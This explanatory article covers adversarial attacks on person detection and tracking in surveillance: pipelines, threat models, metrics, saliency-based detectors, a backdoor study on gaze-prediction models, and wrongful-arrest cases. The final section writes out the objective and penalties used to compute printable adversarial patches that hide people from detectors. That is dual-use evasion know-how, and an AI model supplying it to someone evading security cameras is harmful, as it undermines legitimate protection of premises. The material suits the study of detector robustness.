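# Adversarial robustness of human detection and tracking in video surveillance

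## How surveillance systems find and follow people, and what an adversarial input is

Automated video surveillance uses software to find people in camera footage, follow them from frame to frame, and alert somebody when the scene meets a preset condition. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which such a system keeps working when somebody has designed its input to make it fail. Research on adversarial robustness began with programs that label single photographs. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, write that researchers first reported neural networks' vulnerability to such inputs in 2014 and first demonstrated it through a camera, using printed pictures and a phone, in 2016. Attacks aimed specifically at surveillance cameras followed in 2019, according to Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI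 Surveillance Systems*. Since then, researchers have moved from hiding a person in one image towards corrupting the record of where that person went.

### From a frame to an alarm

A camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames, usually between ten and thirty a second. Each frame goes to a detector, which today is nearly always a neural network trained on many labelled pictures. The detector outputs a list of rectangles, or boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. This raw list contains duplicates and errors. For example, a woman crossing a car park may get a dozen boxes a few pixels apart, with scores of 0.93, 0.88, 0.61 and lower, while a lamp post behind her gets one at 0.22.

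Two clean-up steps follow. First, a confidence threshold discards every box that scores below a chosen value. A threshold of 0.5, for example, removes the box around the lamp post. Next, non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats the process with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Ideally, this leaves one box per person, but when one person walks close to another and is partly hidden behind them, the routine can delete one person's box as a duplicate.

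The system discards any detection that scores below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a person who scores 0.49 is not passed to the rest of the system at all. To hide someone, an attack therefore only has to push the score below the threshold, and dim light may already have lowered it most of the way.

The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which gives each person a number that should stay the same while that person is in view. The usual design is tracking-by-detection, which links people from one frame to the next. *Comparative survey* (Kidane, 2018) describes three steps: predict where each known person will be, match the new boxes to those predictions (called association), and correct each estimate using the matched box. During association, many trackers also compare appearance using a re-identification embedding, a vector that describes how a person looks. If the detector misses someone,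 the tracker must rely on its prediction alone. If association goes wrong, a person's number changes or passes to someone else, an error known as an identity switch.

The chain ends with a rule that triggers an alert and, in most systems, a person who reviews it. Baltimore County's schools in Maryland use a product called Omnilert, which searches camera frames for people and for objects around them that look like guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the software issues an alert, trained safety staff validate or cancel it, and they notify the police only after validating it. French law is similar. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations*, the software that France first permitted for the Paris Olympics looks for predefined situations, such as an intrusion,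 an abandoned object or a crowd movement, and only a human operator may decide what happens next.

A failure at one stage of this chain may not affect the final result. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that suppressing a detection in one frame may achieve little if the tracker recovers the identity a moment later. But a seemingly minor attack that leaves every person detected can do lasting damage if it attaches the wrong history to one of them.

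### Detecting, following, identifying

Detection determines whether a person is present and where. Tracking establishes that a person in one frame is the same person as in the previous frame, without needing a name. Identification determines who the person is, typically by comparing a face with a database of named photographs. The French system may not identify people, because the law prohibits facial recognition, the use of biometric data and automatic cross-checks with police files.

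Whether that distinction protects anyone depends on how far the tracking reaches. The Marshall Project (2025) described Track, a tool from the company Veritone that lets police search footage for people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. It works even when a mask or a bad camera angle obscures the face, and because it uses no biometric data, it falls outside most laws that restrict identification technology. According to an MIT Technology Review report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called it the first nonbiometric tracking system it had seen at scale in the United States and warned that it raises many of the same privacy problems as facial recognition. That warning seems right, since a track stops being anonymous once any camera records the person doing something linked to their name, such as paying by card.

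### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is one that somebody designed to make a model err. Nguyen and colleagues give the standard mathematical form for images. Let $h_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ an image and $y$ the correct answer. An attacker looks for a change $\sigma$ to the pixels such that

$$h_\theta(x+\sigma) \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \lVert\sigma\rVert_p < \eta .$$

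The second condition limits the size of the change, measured by the norm, to $\eta$, which is set low enough that a human viewer notices nothing. In a well-known example, a classifier labels a panda a gibbon after such a change. Cameras blur away changes this faint, so attacks in the physical world use a conspicuous pattern instead, for example on a shirt or a poster. As with invisible changes, a human looking at the scene can usually still find the person easily.

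Darkness, rain, crowding and occlusion (one object blocking the view of another) also make detectors fail, often badly, even when nobody is attacking them. Kidane tested an older colour-based method that first subtracts the static background. It found only one person out of six, because it subtracted slow-moving people along with the background. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places ordinary inaccuracy outside the field. An ordinary failure and a successful attack can look identical to the operator, who sees a person with no box around them. Any claim about an attack therefore needs a clean baseline, which is the error rate of the same system under the same conditions without an attack.

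An adversarial input is designed to fool a model, but the design can be crude. Nguyen and colleagues include masks, make-up and LED glasses among the attacks devised by hand, though they judge that these mostly work on simple algorithms. Crude attacks nevertheless seem common outside the laboratory. NIST reports that the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, and that a later suspect in a US$2.5 million fraud used wigs. Researchers studying a commercial detector of phishing pages found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the model had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing perturbations. None of these cases involves a person detector on a street camera, and someone trying to fool a face check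 at a laptop has far more chances to retry. Still, they suggest that a defender who prepares only for optimised patterns will be unprepared for the more common attacks.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies the attacker's access, knowledge, and goals. Without one, an attack's success rate is meaningless.

A digital attack alters the pixels of the video, so the attacker needs access to the file or to the connection between camera and computer. A physical attack alters the scene or the sensor, and has to work despite the effects of printing, folds in cloth, changing light, distance and the camera's processing. NIST calls both kinds evasion when they target a trained model in use. Poisoning tampers with the data or the model during training.

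NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box conditions favour the attacker, so researchers use them to find the worst case. They include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defence. Black-box attacks on classifiers have succeeded with fewer than 1,000 queries, but a person walking past a station camera cannot see the system's confidence scores. The realistic option for that person is a transfer attack, which means computing the attack on a model they have and hoping it also works on the one behind the camera.

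Studies of person detectors often combine full knowledge of one detector with attacks on unknown ones. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows one detector completely, computes an adversarial patch on it, and then wears the patch in front of unknown detectors at varying angles, distances and positions in the frame. The experiments displayed the patch on a flat screen to keep measurements repeatable, which is sensible in a laboratory but does not test how the patch would behave on cloth.

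The attacker's aim decides which stage of the pipeline has to fail:

- *Hiding a person.* The detector misses somebody who is there, and an alarm that depends on detection stays silent.
- *Inventing a person.* The detector reports somebody who is not there. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that some attacks work on the post-processing of boxes and can flood a system with ghost detections, which distracts its operators.
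- *Confusing two people.* Everyone remains detected, but the tracker swaps their numbers or continues a track along a false path.

Nguyen and colleagues also divide attacks with any of these aims into untargeted and targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as wrongly matching the face at the gate to a specific employee. Targeted attacks are harder, and most people who only want to avoid being tracked by a camera don't need them.

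### Counting the errors

To score a detector, testers draw the true boxes by hand and compare them with the reported ones. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the reported box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 40 × 100 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Many tests count an IoU of 0.5 or more as a correct detection. If the reported box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 0.43, and these tests would count both a false detection and a missed person.

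Precision is the share of reported detections that are people. Recall is the share of people present that the detector reports. Suppose a test set shows 100 people, first in ordinary clothes and then with each of them wearing an adversarial patch:

| | Ordinary clothes | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| People present | 100 | 100 |
| Boxes reported | 95 | 45 |
| Boxes that match a person | 90 | 40 |
| Precision | 90/95 = 95% | 40/45 = 89% |
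| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 40/100 = 40% |

Recall falls sharply, but precision hardly changes because the few remaining boxes are mostly right. An attack that adds boxes where there are no people lowers precision instead. Adding 40 such boxes to the first column would cut precision to 90/135, or 67%, and leave recall at 90%. An identity switch changes neither figure, because the boxes are still in the right places and only their identity numbers are wrong.

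The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of people or frames for which the attack produces the intended error, but papers differ in whom they count. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 people in ordinary clothes and 60 of the same 100 when they wear a patch. Some papers count everyone the detector missed with the patch, which gives an ASR of 60%. Others count only the 90 people the detector had found in ordinary clothes. If the ten it missed at first stay missed, the patch hid 50 of those 90, which gives 56%. Under either convention, the patch raised the miss rate by 50 percentage points. The gap between the two conventions is wider for weaker detectors. If a detector misses half of all people on a dark evening, a blank sheet of paper would have an ASR of 50% under the first definition.

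Changing the threshold affects all these figures. Lowering it generally raises recall but also causes more false alarms, such as lamp posts detected as people. A vendor can therefore make a system appear more robust to hiding by lowering the threshold, while someone else has to review the extra false alarms.

### Who misleads a camera, and what the errors cost

The most obvious attacker is an intruder who wants to enter a building or leave a shop without setting off an alarm. Others have done nothing wrong and object to being followed. Euronews' *Mode anti-tracking* (2026) features a start-up that makes clothes to counter AI-equipped cameras. Testers also attack systems, to find failures before somebody else does. The detector receives the same pixels whatever the attacker's motive, so no engineering choice can make a defence work against a burglar's jumper but not against the same jumper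 on a demonstrator.

People who run cameras have clear reasons to use video analysis software. In Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, France's interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, defended an extension of the French trial by saying the software helps operators who have many screens to watch and need an alert when something abnormal happens. StateScoop reported that Veritone offers Track for finding suspects and missing people, including trafficking victims. Such systems can also save shopkeepers money, so anyone who defeats one imposes a cost on them. In Boursorama's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol*, a Paris pharmacist estimated that a service costing her €200 a month saves her €4,000 of stolen goods a year, and she no longer needs a guard.

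Opponents question both the purpose of these systems and their performance. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net describes the law of August 2026, which extended the trial to the end of 2030, as a considerable addition to already ample police surveillance powers. In the Public Sénat report, the senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie objected that the software fails on crowd movements and the carrying of weapons, and gives uneven results on abandoned objects. The French Sénat found that users, including the Paris police and the railways, unanimously praised the technology, but it judged the results too limited to justify either keeping or dropping it. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser at France's national human-rights commission, reports that parliamentarians and the official evaluation committee saw no significant contribution to security at the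 Games. The public benefit of these systems in France therefore remains uncertain even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

A missed detection can let an intruder succeed, and a false alarm can endanger people as well as waste time, as happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County on 20 October 2025. Omnilert sent an alert at 7:04 p.m. and staff cancelled it within two minutes. The principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer at 7:17, and police arrived at 7:23 and drew guns on a student with a bag of crisps. The state's education inspector found, according to The Baltimore Banner, that the position and angle of the student's hand had triggered the software, and that zooming in on the image on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. Of the thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% had required a call to the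 police. Nobody attacked this system, but a process that relies on staff dismissing nearly every alert, and on every colleague noticing the dismissal, would cope poorly with an attack that produced many false detections.

The most serious recorded errors come from identification. In 2025, investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work at the time. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The ACLU has counted at least 15 arrests like his since 2019.

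Facial recognition software returns the most similar faces in its database, so if the culprit is not in the database, every face it returns is wrong. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports this point from the complaint in another Florida case. When a witness then picks the lookalike out of a photo line-up, that choice seems to confirm the false match independently.

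Police can decline to act on a facial recognition match. Police arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, after one such match. Her lawsuit alleges that the neighbouring West Fargo department saw the same match and declined to seek charges based on it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. A federal judge in Kentucky held in November 2026 that the US constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported.

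No report of these arrests mentions an adversarial input, and face matching is a different task from tracking, but a tracker can supply the image used for matching. If a track switches from a thief to a bystander, whether by accident or through deliberate interference, the clearest face on that track may be the bystander's, and an investigator would then send that face to the database.

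## Visual saliency and the cognitive-science approach to detecting people

A detector has to search a whole frame for people, which was very slow in older programs. Human viewers look at a few places in a scene first, so a model that predicts those places could guide the search. Cognitive scientists have built such models since the 1980s. They call the quality that draws the eye visual saliency, and their models output a saliency map, an image whose brightness predicts where human viewers will look.

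### How people choose where to look

*Computational models* (2015), a review of the field, describes two kinds of influence on attention, bottom-up and top-down. Bottom-up attention depends only on the image, so a red coat on snow attracts the eye whether or not anyone is looking for it. Top-down attention depends on the viewer's goal. Someone waiting for a friend scans faces and ignores a much brighter shop sign.

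The bottom-up theory starts from Koch and Ullman's 1985 paper, *Shifts in selective visual attention*. They suggested that the brain registers elementary features, such as colour, orientation and direction of movement, in parallel, each in its own map of the visual field, while a single focus of detailed processing moves across the scene. Itti and Koch (2001) describe this model, which centred on the saliency map, as the first explicit architecture for controlling attention that neurons could plausibly implement.

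Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, turned the idea into a program that works on photographs:

1. The program copies the image at nine scales, from full size down to 1/256 of the width and height.
2. It subtracts coarse copies from fine ones, which leaves only places that differ from their surroundings. It does this for brightness (6 maps), colour (12) and edge orientation (24), making 42 maps.
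3. It strengthens maps that have one outstanding peak and weakens maps that have many similar peaks.
4. It merges the 42 maps into three, one each for brightness, colour and orientation, and averages those into the saliency map.
5. It attends to the brightest point, suppresses that point for a while, and moves to the next brightest.

Step 3 makes a person's saliency depend on everything else in view. The program scales each map to a fixed maximum $M$, computes the average $\bar m$ of the other peaks, and multiplies the map by $(M-\bar m)^2$. If $M$ is 10 and one person wears a red coat in a grey crowd, the other peaks in the colour map might average 2, so the program multiplies the map by 64. If the same person wears the same coat in a crowd mostly dressed in red, the other peaks might average 9, and the program multiplies the map by 1.

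Itti and colleagues' model reproduced two well-known results about human visual search. It always attended first to an object with a unique colour or orientation, however many other objects surrounded it. When only a combination of features distinguished the target, such as a red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, search time grew with the number of bars. They also tested the model on a photograph in which two people stood out by their colour. Random noise in brightness had little effect, but noise similar to the people's distinguishing colour made the model attend to other things first. Although this was not an adversarial test, it shows how a busy background can lower a person's rank in the order of attention without changing the person's appearance.

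Itti and colleagues presented the saliency map as a quick way to choose a few locations for slower recognition programs to examine. This suits surveillance because a camera over a car park records mostly tarmac, and a program that examines every part of every frame spends most of its time examining tarmac.

Surveillance is a search task, but the usual saliency models predict free viewing, in which people look at a picture with no particular goal. *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* concludes that the predictions of saliency models do not generalise to search. In *Learning to Model Task-Oriented Attention*, a free-viewing model did worse when people were looking for bottles, cars or chairs, because these objects were small or inconspicuous. An intruder in a dark coat beside a dark wall is also small and inconspicuous. *Assessing the allocation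 of attention during visual search using digit-tracking* compares saliency with two other possible guides for people looking for a pedestrian, the visual features of a person and the general layout of the scene. The three differed significantly in how well they predicted where people searched.

### The 2017 pipeline

Gajjar, Gurnani and Khandhediya (2017) combined a saliency model with an older kind of person detector in *Human Detection and Tracking for Video Surveillance*. They used 17,089 colour frames of 320 × 240 pixels from a public dataset filmed from above at three locations on the Ohio State University campus.

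Gajjar and colleagues' detector describes each part of the image by a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records how sharply brightness changes and in which directions. A standing person produces a typical arrangement of edges at the head, shoulders and legs. A support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples, then labels the description as a person or not. They trained this classifier on cropped pictures of people and random pieces of background. It classified 98.32% of the training examples correctly, which is weak evidence of how well it would classify new images. To find people in a whole frame, the detector slides a fixed-size window across the image and classifies each position.

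For the saliency map they used ML-Net, a neural network that other researchers had trained to predict where people look. They first tried to draw boxes around the bright regions of the map, but the regions faded gradually at the edges and gave no clear border. Instead, they multiplied the frame by the map, pixel by pixel:

$$I'(x,y)=S(x,y)\,I(x,y)$$

Here $I$ is the frame and $S$ is the saliency, assumed to range from 0 to 1. Pixels in salient areas stay almost unchanged, while those in non-salient areas turn black. The support vector machine then searches the darkened frame $I'$.

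The last step, which runs only after the recording has ended, groups detections into paths. The program stores the position and HOG description of every detected person. It then applies k-means, which divides data into a preset number of groups, $k$, by assigning each item to the group with the nearest average. Gajjar and colleagues set $k$ to the largest number of people detected in any one frame. They ran the algorithm from 100 random starting points, kept the tightest grouping and treated each group as one person's path. They published no measure of the paths' accuracy.

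### Did saliency improve detection?

Gajjar and colleagues reported the precision, recall and times below, and the other figures are calculated from them. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

| | Ordinary frames | Frames multiplied by saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 12.36% | 83.11% |
| Recall | 93.12% | 41.27% |
| F1 score | 21.8% | 55.2% |
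| Share of people missed | 6.9% | 58.7% |
| Out of 1,000 people, found | 931 | 413 |
| Out of 1,000 people, missed | 69 | 587 |
| False detections alongside them | about 6,600 | about 84 |
| Execution time | 1,768.29 s | 23.00 s |

The paper calls the result excellent, and F1 more than doubled. An operator could not have used the original system, because seven of every eight boxes contained no person. But the share of people missed rose more than eightfold. The paper lists lower recall as one of the aims and credits saliency with achieving it. It seems to confuse recall with false alarms, since no surveillance operator wants a system to find fewer of the people present.

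Saliency removed about 12.6 false detections for each additional person missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. A shop that wants a rough count of visitors might accept the extra misses, because it can correct for a stable miss rate. A perimeter fence alarm has to detect the one person who is there, and missing that person is usually far worse than having to dismiss 13 false detections.

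A person usually appears in many frames, which partly makes up for the design's low detection rate. If each frame gave an independent 41.27% chance of detection, the chance of missing someone in ten consecutive frames would be only 0.5%. But the misses are unlikely to be independent. Someone in a grey coat on a grey path stays inconspicuous from one frame to the next, so the system would tend to miss the same people throughout.

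The comparison also lacks a control for the detection threshold. A support vector machine scores each window, and a stricter threshold would have raised precision and lowered recall without any saliency map. Gajjar and colleagues reported one operating point for each version, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether saliency did better than raising the threshold.

Saliency made the method 77 times faster, but the best time without it was 1,768 seconds, almost half an hour, for a single image. Even if the program tested a window at all 76,800 pixel positions, it spent 23 milliseconds on each, which suggests inefficient code. If the faster time of 23 seconds is also for one image, a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 690 frames while the program processes one. The paper fairly claims that saliency makes the method more feasible, but the method remained far from real time.

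### ViS-HuD and later work

In *ViS-HuD*, Gajjar, Khandhediya and colleagues (2018) kept the multiplication but replaced the old detector with DetectNet, a neural network that divides the image into a grid and predicts whether each square contains a person and where to draw the bounding box. They scaled the ML-Net map by 0.8 before multiplying. They also trained the detector on the multiplied images, so it learned from the same kind of image it would later search.

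They compared the detector with and without saliency on two collections of street photographs. Saliency raised accuracy on Penn-Fudan from 81.3% to 85.7% and lowered the average miss rate on TUD-Brussels from 67% to 57.9%. The miss rate is more informative because it averages the share of people missed at nine fixed rates of false detections, from one per hundred images to one per image. Saliency therefore reduced misses without adding false alarms, which the 2017 figures could not establish. The result also suggests that multiplying by a saliency map does not inevitably cause the heavy loss of recall seen in 2017.

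The paper's headline results are better still, at 91.4% accuracy and a 53% miss rate, but they come from training on both collections together. The paper doesn't report results for the same training without saliency, so the additional pictures may explain this further gain. The lead over rival detectors is also small. ViS-HuD was correct on 942 of 1,030 Penn-Fudan test images, against 931 for Fast R-CNN, a standard neural detector. Penn-Fudan contains only 170 photographs, which the researchers multiplied by mirroring and slightly rotating each one. The sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 14 versions of each photograph, so a difference of 11 test images could come from a single photograph.

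No saliency-guided detector of people appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, but engineers have applied the idea to other targets. *Saliency-Guided Deep Learning for Bridge Defect Detection in Drone Imagery* (2025) added saliency to YOLOX, a neural detector, to find damage in bridges. Mean average precision, which summarises precision over the range of recall, rose from 0.91 to 0.99. In the examples shown, the new version found almost all the defects that plain YOLOX had missed. A similar gain for people is doubtful, because a pedestrian in a street full of signs may not stand out the way a crack often does from the concrete around it.

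Other recent work replaces free-viewing saliency with maps of goal-directed search. *Gaze-DETR* (2026) detects small drones in infrared images using a priority map, which ranks locations by relevance to the target as well as contrast. The map is derived from records of where people looked while searching. *TDSal* (Mizrakli and Capin, 2026) takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Count People", and predicts where a viewer with that task would look. Mizrakli and Capin trained and tested the model on 1,968 pairs of pictures and eye-tracking maps covering four tasks, and its predictions correlated with the human maps at 0.64 on the test pictures. They did not use the maps to detect people, but a map for counting people is a more natural fit for surveillance than ML-Net's, which came from free-viewing data.

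Video also captures motion, which Koch and Ullman included among the elementary features. ML-Net ignores motion because it processes one still frame at a time. A walking person in dull clothes may stand out only by moving, so the saliency stage discards the evidence most likely to reveal them. Gajjar and colleagues planned in 2017 to add optical flow, which measures how image regions move between frames. Harari (2012), in *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition*, found that a computer did not learn what hands look like from unlabelled video using saliency alone, but did learn by detecting moments when a moving thing displaced a stationary one.

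### How an adversarial input could exploit the design

Neither the 2017 paper nor ViS-HuD tests adversarial inputs, so their results describe only performance on ordinary inputs. The weaknesses described in this part are inferred from how the systems work.

A person has to survive the saliency stage before the classifier can find them. Let $r_s$ be the share of people whom the saliency map leaves visible, and $r_c$ the share of those whom the classifier then detects. The recall of the whole system is their product:

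$$R=r_s\times r_c$$

If the saliency stage and the classifier each keep 90% of the people who reach them, the system finds 81%. If an attack then halves the saliency stage's recall $r_s$ to 45%, the system's recall drops to 40.5%, even though the classifier works as well as before. An attacker can target whichever stage is easier to fool, and making the classifier more robust cannot recover people whom the saliency stage removed.

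The 2017 figures allow a rough estimate. If the classifier still found 93.12% of the people who remained visible, the saliency stage kept only 41.27/93.12, or 44.3%, and even a perfect classifier would have missed more than half of everyone present. The true share may be higher, because multiplication also changes what the classifier sees. HOG depends on how brightness changes across the image, and the product rule of calculus gives the change in the multiplied frame as

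$$\nabla(SI)=S\,\nabla I+I\,\nabla S .$$

The first term is the person's real outline, dimmed by the map. The second adds edges wherever the saliency changes. Gajjar and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2018, when blurring sometimes produced abrupt edges that confused the network during training. In 2017 they had used the multiplied frames only after training the classifier, so the classifier had never learned to ignore such edges. Anyone testing a system like this should therefore measure $r_s$ separately by counting how many people fall in the dark parts of the map.

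Where saliency is exactly zero, the pixels become zero and the classifier can't recover the outline from them. Some of the outline survives where saliency is low but above zero, unless rounding removes it. For instance, if the program stores brightness in whole steps, an edge 20 steps high at a saliency of 0.02 shrinks to 0.4 of a step and can disappear.

Multiplication could also offer some protection, because it darkens any pattern in a dull part of the scene, including one placed there to create false detections. But a bright printed pattern on a shirt would probably survive because it is conspicuous. Wearing one to fool the classifier may even make the attacker more salient, so an attack on one stage can work against an attack on the other. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

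A surveillance system could follow the original theory and search the salient areas first, then the rest as time allows. The program that Itti and colleagues built works similarly, ranking locations and visiting them in order without deleting the less salient ones. This repair would still produce early results and could eventually recover the people whom multiplication by saliency hides, but it would lose much of the time saved and bring back many of the false detections.

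The tracking step has a separate weakness: a single frame can set $k$ for an entire recording. Suppose two people walk about for ten minutes, or 18,000 frames, and the detector never finds more than two people except in one frame, where it detects both of them and reports three false detections. The program then sets $k$ to 5 and divides the recording into five groups, which usually breaks the real paths into pieces. An attacker who can cause a few false detections for a thirtieth of a second could therefore damage the tracks of everyone in the recording.

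This is likely in long recordings even without an attacker, because about one in six of the 2017 system's detections was false and the frame with the most detections sets $k$. The rule can also set $k$ too low. If ten people cross the scene one at a time and the detector never reports more than one at once, $k$ is 1 and all ten become a single path. Ignoring counts that last only a frame or two would prevent a brief burst of false detections from setting $k$, but would not separate the ten people. Trackers that link boxes from one frame to the next do not have to fix the number of people in advance.

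### Published attacks on saliency models

Researchers have attacked saliency models directly, though not as part of a person detector. In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*, Borji, Che and colleagues (2019) altered photographs in ways a human viewer would not notice and measured the effect on 12 versions of neural saliency models. They scored each saliency map by its correlation with where people had looked. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means the map tends to be bright where people did not look.

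| | Correlation with human gaze, across the 12 versions |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.70 to 0.81 |
| Targeted attack, which pulls the map towards the salient areas of another picture | 0.27 to 0.42 |
| Untargeted attack, which only pushes the map away from its original answer | −0.16 to −0.47 |

The untargeted attack is closer to what a person trying to hide would need, since it moves predicted attention away from the salient parts of the picture. Combining a coarse and a fine view of the image gave little protection, although earlier work had suggested it might make networks more robust. Access to only the model's earlier layers could be enough to carry out the attack.

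However, a change computed on one model only slightly reduced the performance of another, even when the two were variants of the same design. An attacker would therefore need to know which saliency model a camera system used. This evidence suggests that using a private model gives some protection, since an attacker can more easily obtain a published one such as ML-Net.

Borji and colleagues' attack was purely digital, and they did not attack ML-Net. They also did not measure how many people a detector would miss as a result. A saliency map can correlate poorly with human gaze and still leave a particular person bright enough to find. *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021) shows an example in which optimised noise lowers the predicted saliency of exactly the regions that were salient before. This is closer to the relevant failure, but it is also digital.

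These attacks mislead the model about where people look. *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision* (Mateescu, 2022) instead discusses altering an image so that human viewers look elsewhere. If a distraction draws human attention away from a person, even a saliency model that predicts human attention perfectly will mark that person as unimportant, and the search will skip them. Making the model more faithful to human vision would not fix this, because the surveillance system's purpose is to find people whether or not they attract attention.

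Attackers can also tamper with training. Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Follow My Eyes*, studied models that predict the sequence of places a person will look at while searching for a named object. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen signal appears in the input. One version made the model predict a search for the wrong object, cutting the share of predicted searches that ended on the right object by up to 61%. Another increased the predicted viewing time by more than a set margin in up to 93.5% of cases, and needed only 540 altered training examples, or 2.5% of the total.

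This attack requires control over some of the training data or a pretrained model that others download. That is a realistic concern for saliency-based surveillance, because eye-tracking data is expensive and developers tend to reuse what exists, as both Gajjar teams did with ML-Net. Romero and colleagues tried five existing defences, and none removed the backdoor while keeping the model useful. Fine-pruning, which deletes parts of the network that ordinary inputs rarely activate, removed the backdoor but left the predictions too poor to use.

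## How a pattern makes a detector miss a person

Disrupting a saliency map can keep the detector from examining a person at all, but most published attacks on person detection target the detector itself. The attacker wears or carries an adversarial patch that covers part of the body and leaves the head and limbs visible. If the patch works, every box around that person scores below the confidence threshold.

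### The attacker's objective

An attacker who knows a detector's parameters can compute a patch in much the same way as an engineer trains a network. Training adjusts the network to suit the pictures, whereas the attack leaves the network unchanged and adjusts a picture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, started with a square of random colours and had a program repeat four steps:

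1. Paste the patch onto the people in a set of photographs, with small random changes to its angle, size and brightness.
2. Run the detector and record its scores.
3. Work out, for each pixel of the patch, which change of colour would lower the scores.
4. Change every pixel slightly in that direction.

Later researchers have mostly kept this procedure. It looks for the patch $p$ that gives the smallest value of

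$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_i\, s_i\big(x\oplus t(p)\big)\Big]+\alpha L_{\text{print}}(p)+\beta L_{\text{smooth}}(p).$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $t$ is a simulated change of view or light, and $\oplus$ pastes the changed patch onto the person. The detector gives the $i$-th box a score of $s_i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all photographs and simulated changes. The last two terms penalize patterns that a printer or camera would spoil, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights.

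The formula uses the highest score because one box above the detection threshold is enough to reveal a person. The boxes for the woman in the car park scored 0.93, 0.88, 0.61 and lower. If a patch cut the top two scores to 0.30 but left the third at 0.61, a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still find her. An average could be low even when one box still reveals the person, since ten boxes at 0.1 and one at 0.9 average only 0.17.

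Averaging the score over simulated changes, which researchers call expectation over transformation, helps the patch work in more than one view. But a low average score does not guarantee the most missed detections. Suppose a person scores 0.05 in sunlight and 0.60 in shade with pattern A, and 0.40 in both with pattern B. At a detection threshold of 0.5, B hides the person in both conditions while A hides them only in sunlight, even though A has the lower average score (0.325 versus 0.40).

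Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, use an additional term that comes closer to counting the misses. For a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, they calculate

$$\hat S=\sigma\big(k(\tau-s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and $k$ sets its steepness. With an illustrative $k$ of 10, B earns 0.73 in both conditions, while A earns 0.99 in sunlight and 0.27 in shade, an average of 0.63. B now comes out ahead. The same distinction matters when testing a detector, because a fall in average confidence does not reveal how many people the detector missed.

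In Huang and colleagues' filmed tests, the detector YOLOv5 gave an average confidence of 84.30% across 525 images of people in ordinary clothes and 39.38% across 525 images of people in adversarial clothing. The attack brought the score below 0.5 in 392 of the adversarial-clothing images, or 75%, without having to push scores close to zero.

The two penalties keep the pattern within what a printer can produce and a camera can resolve. Thys and colleagues define them as

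$$L_{\text{print}}=\sum_{p_{ij}}\min_{c\in C}|p_{ij}-c|,\qquad L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(p_{ij}-p_{i+1,j})^2+(p_{ij}-p_{i,j+1})^2},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the colour of one pixel in the patch and $C$ is the set of colours a printer can reproduce. The printing penalty adds up how far each pixel is from the nearest printable colour. The smoothness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

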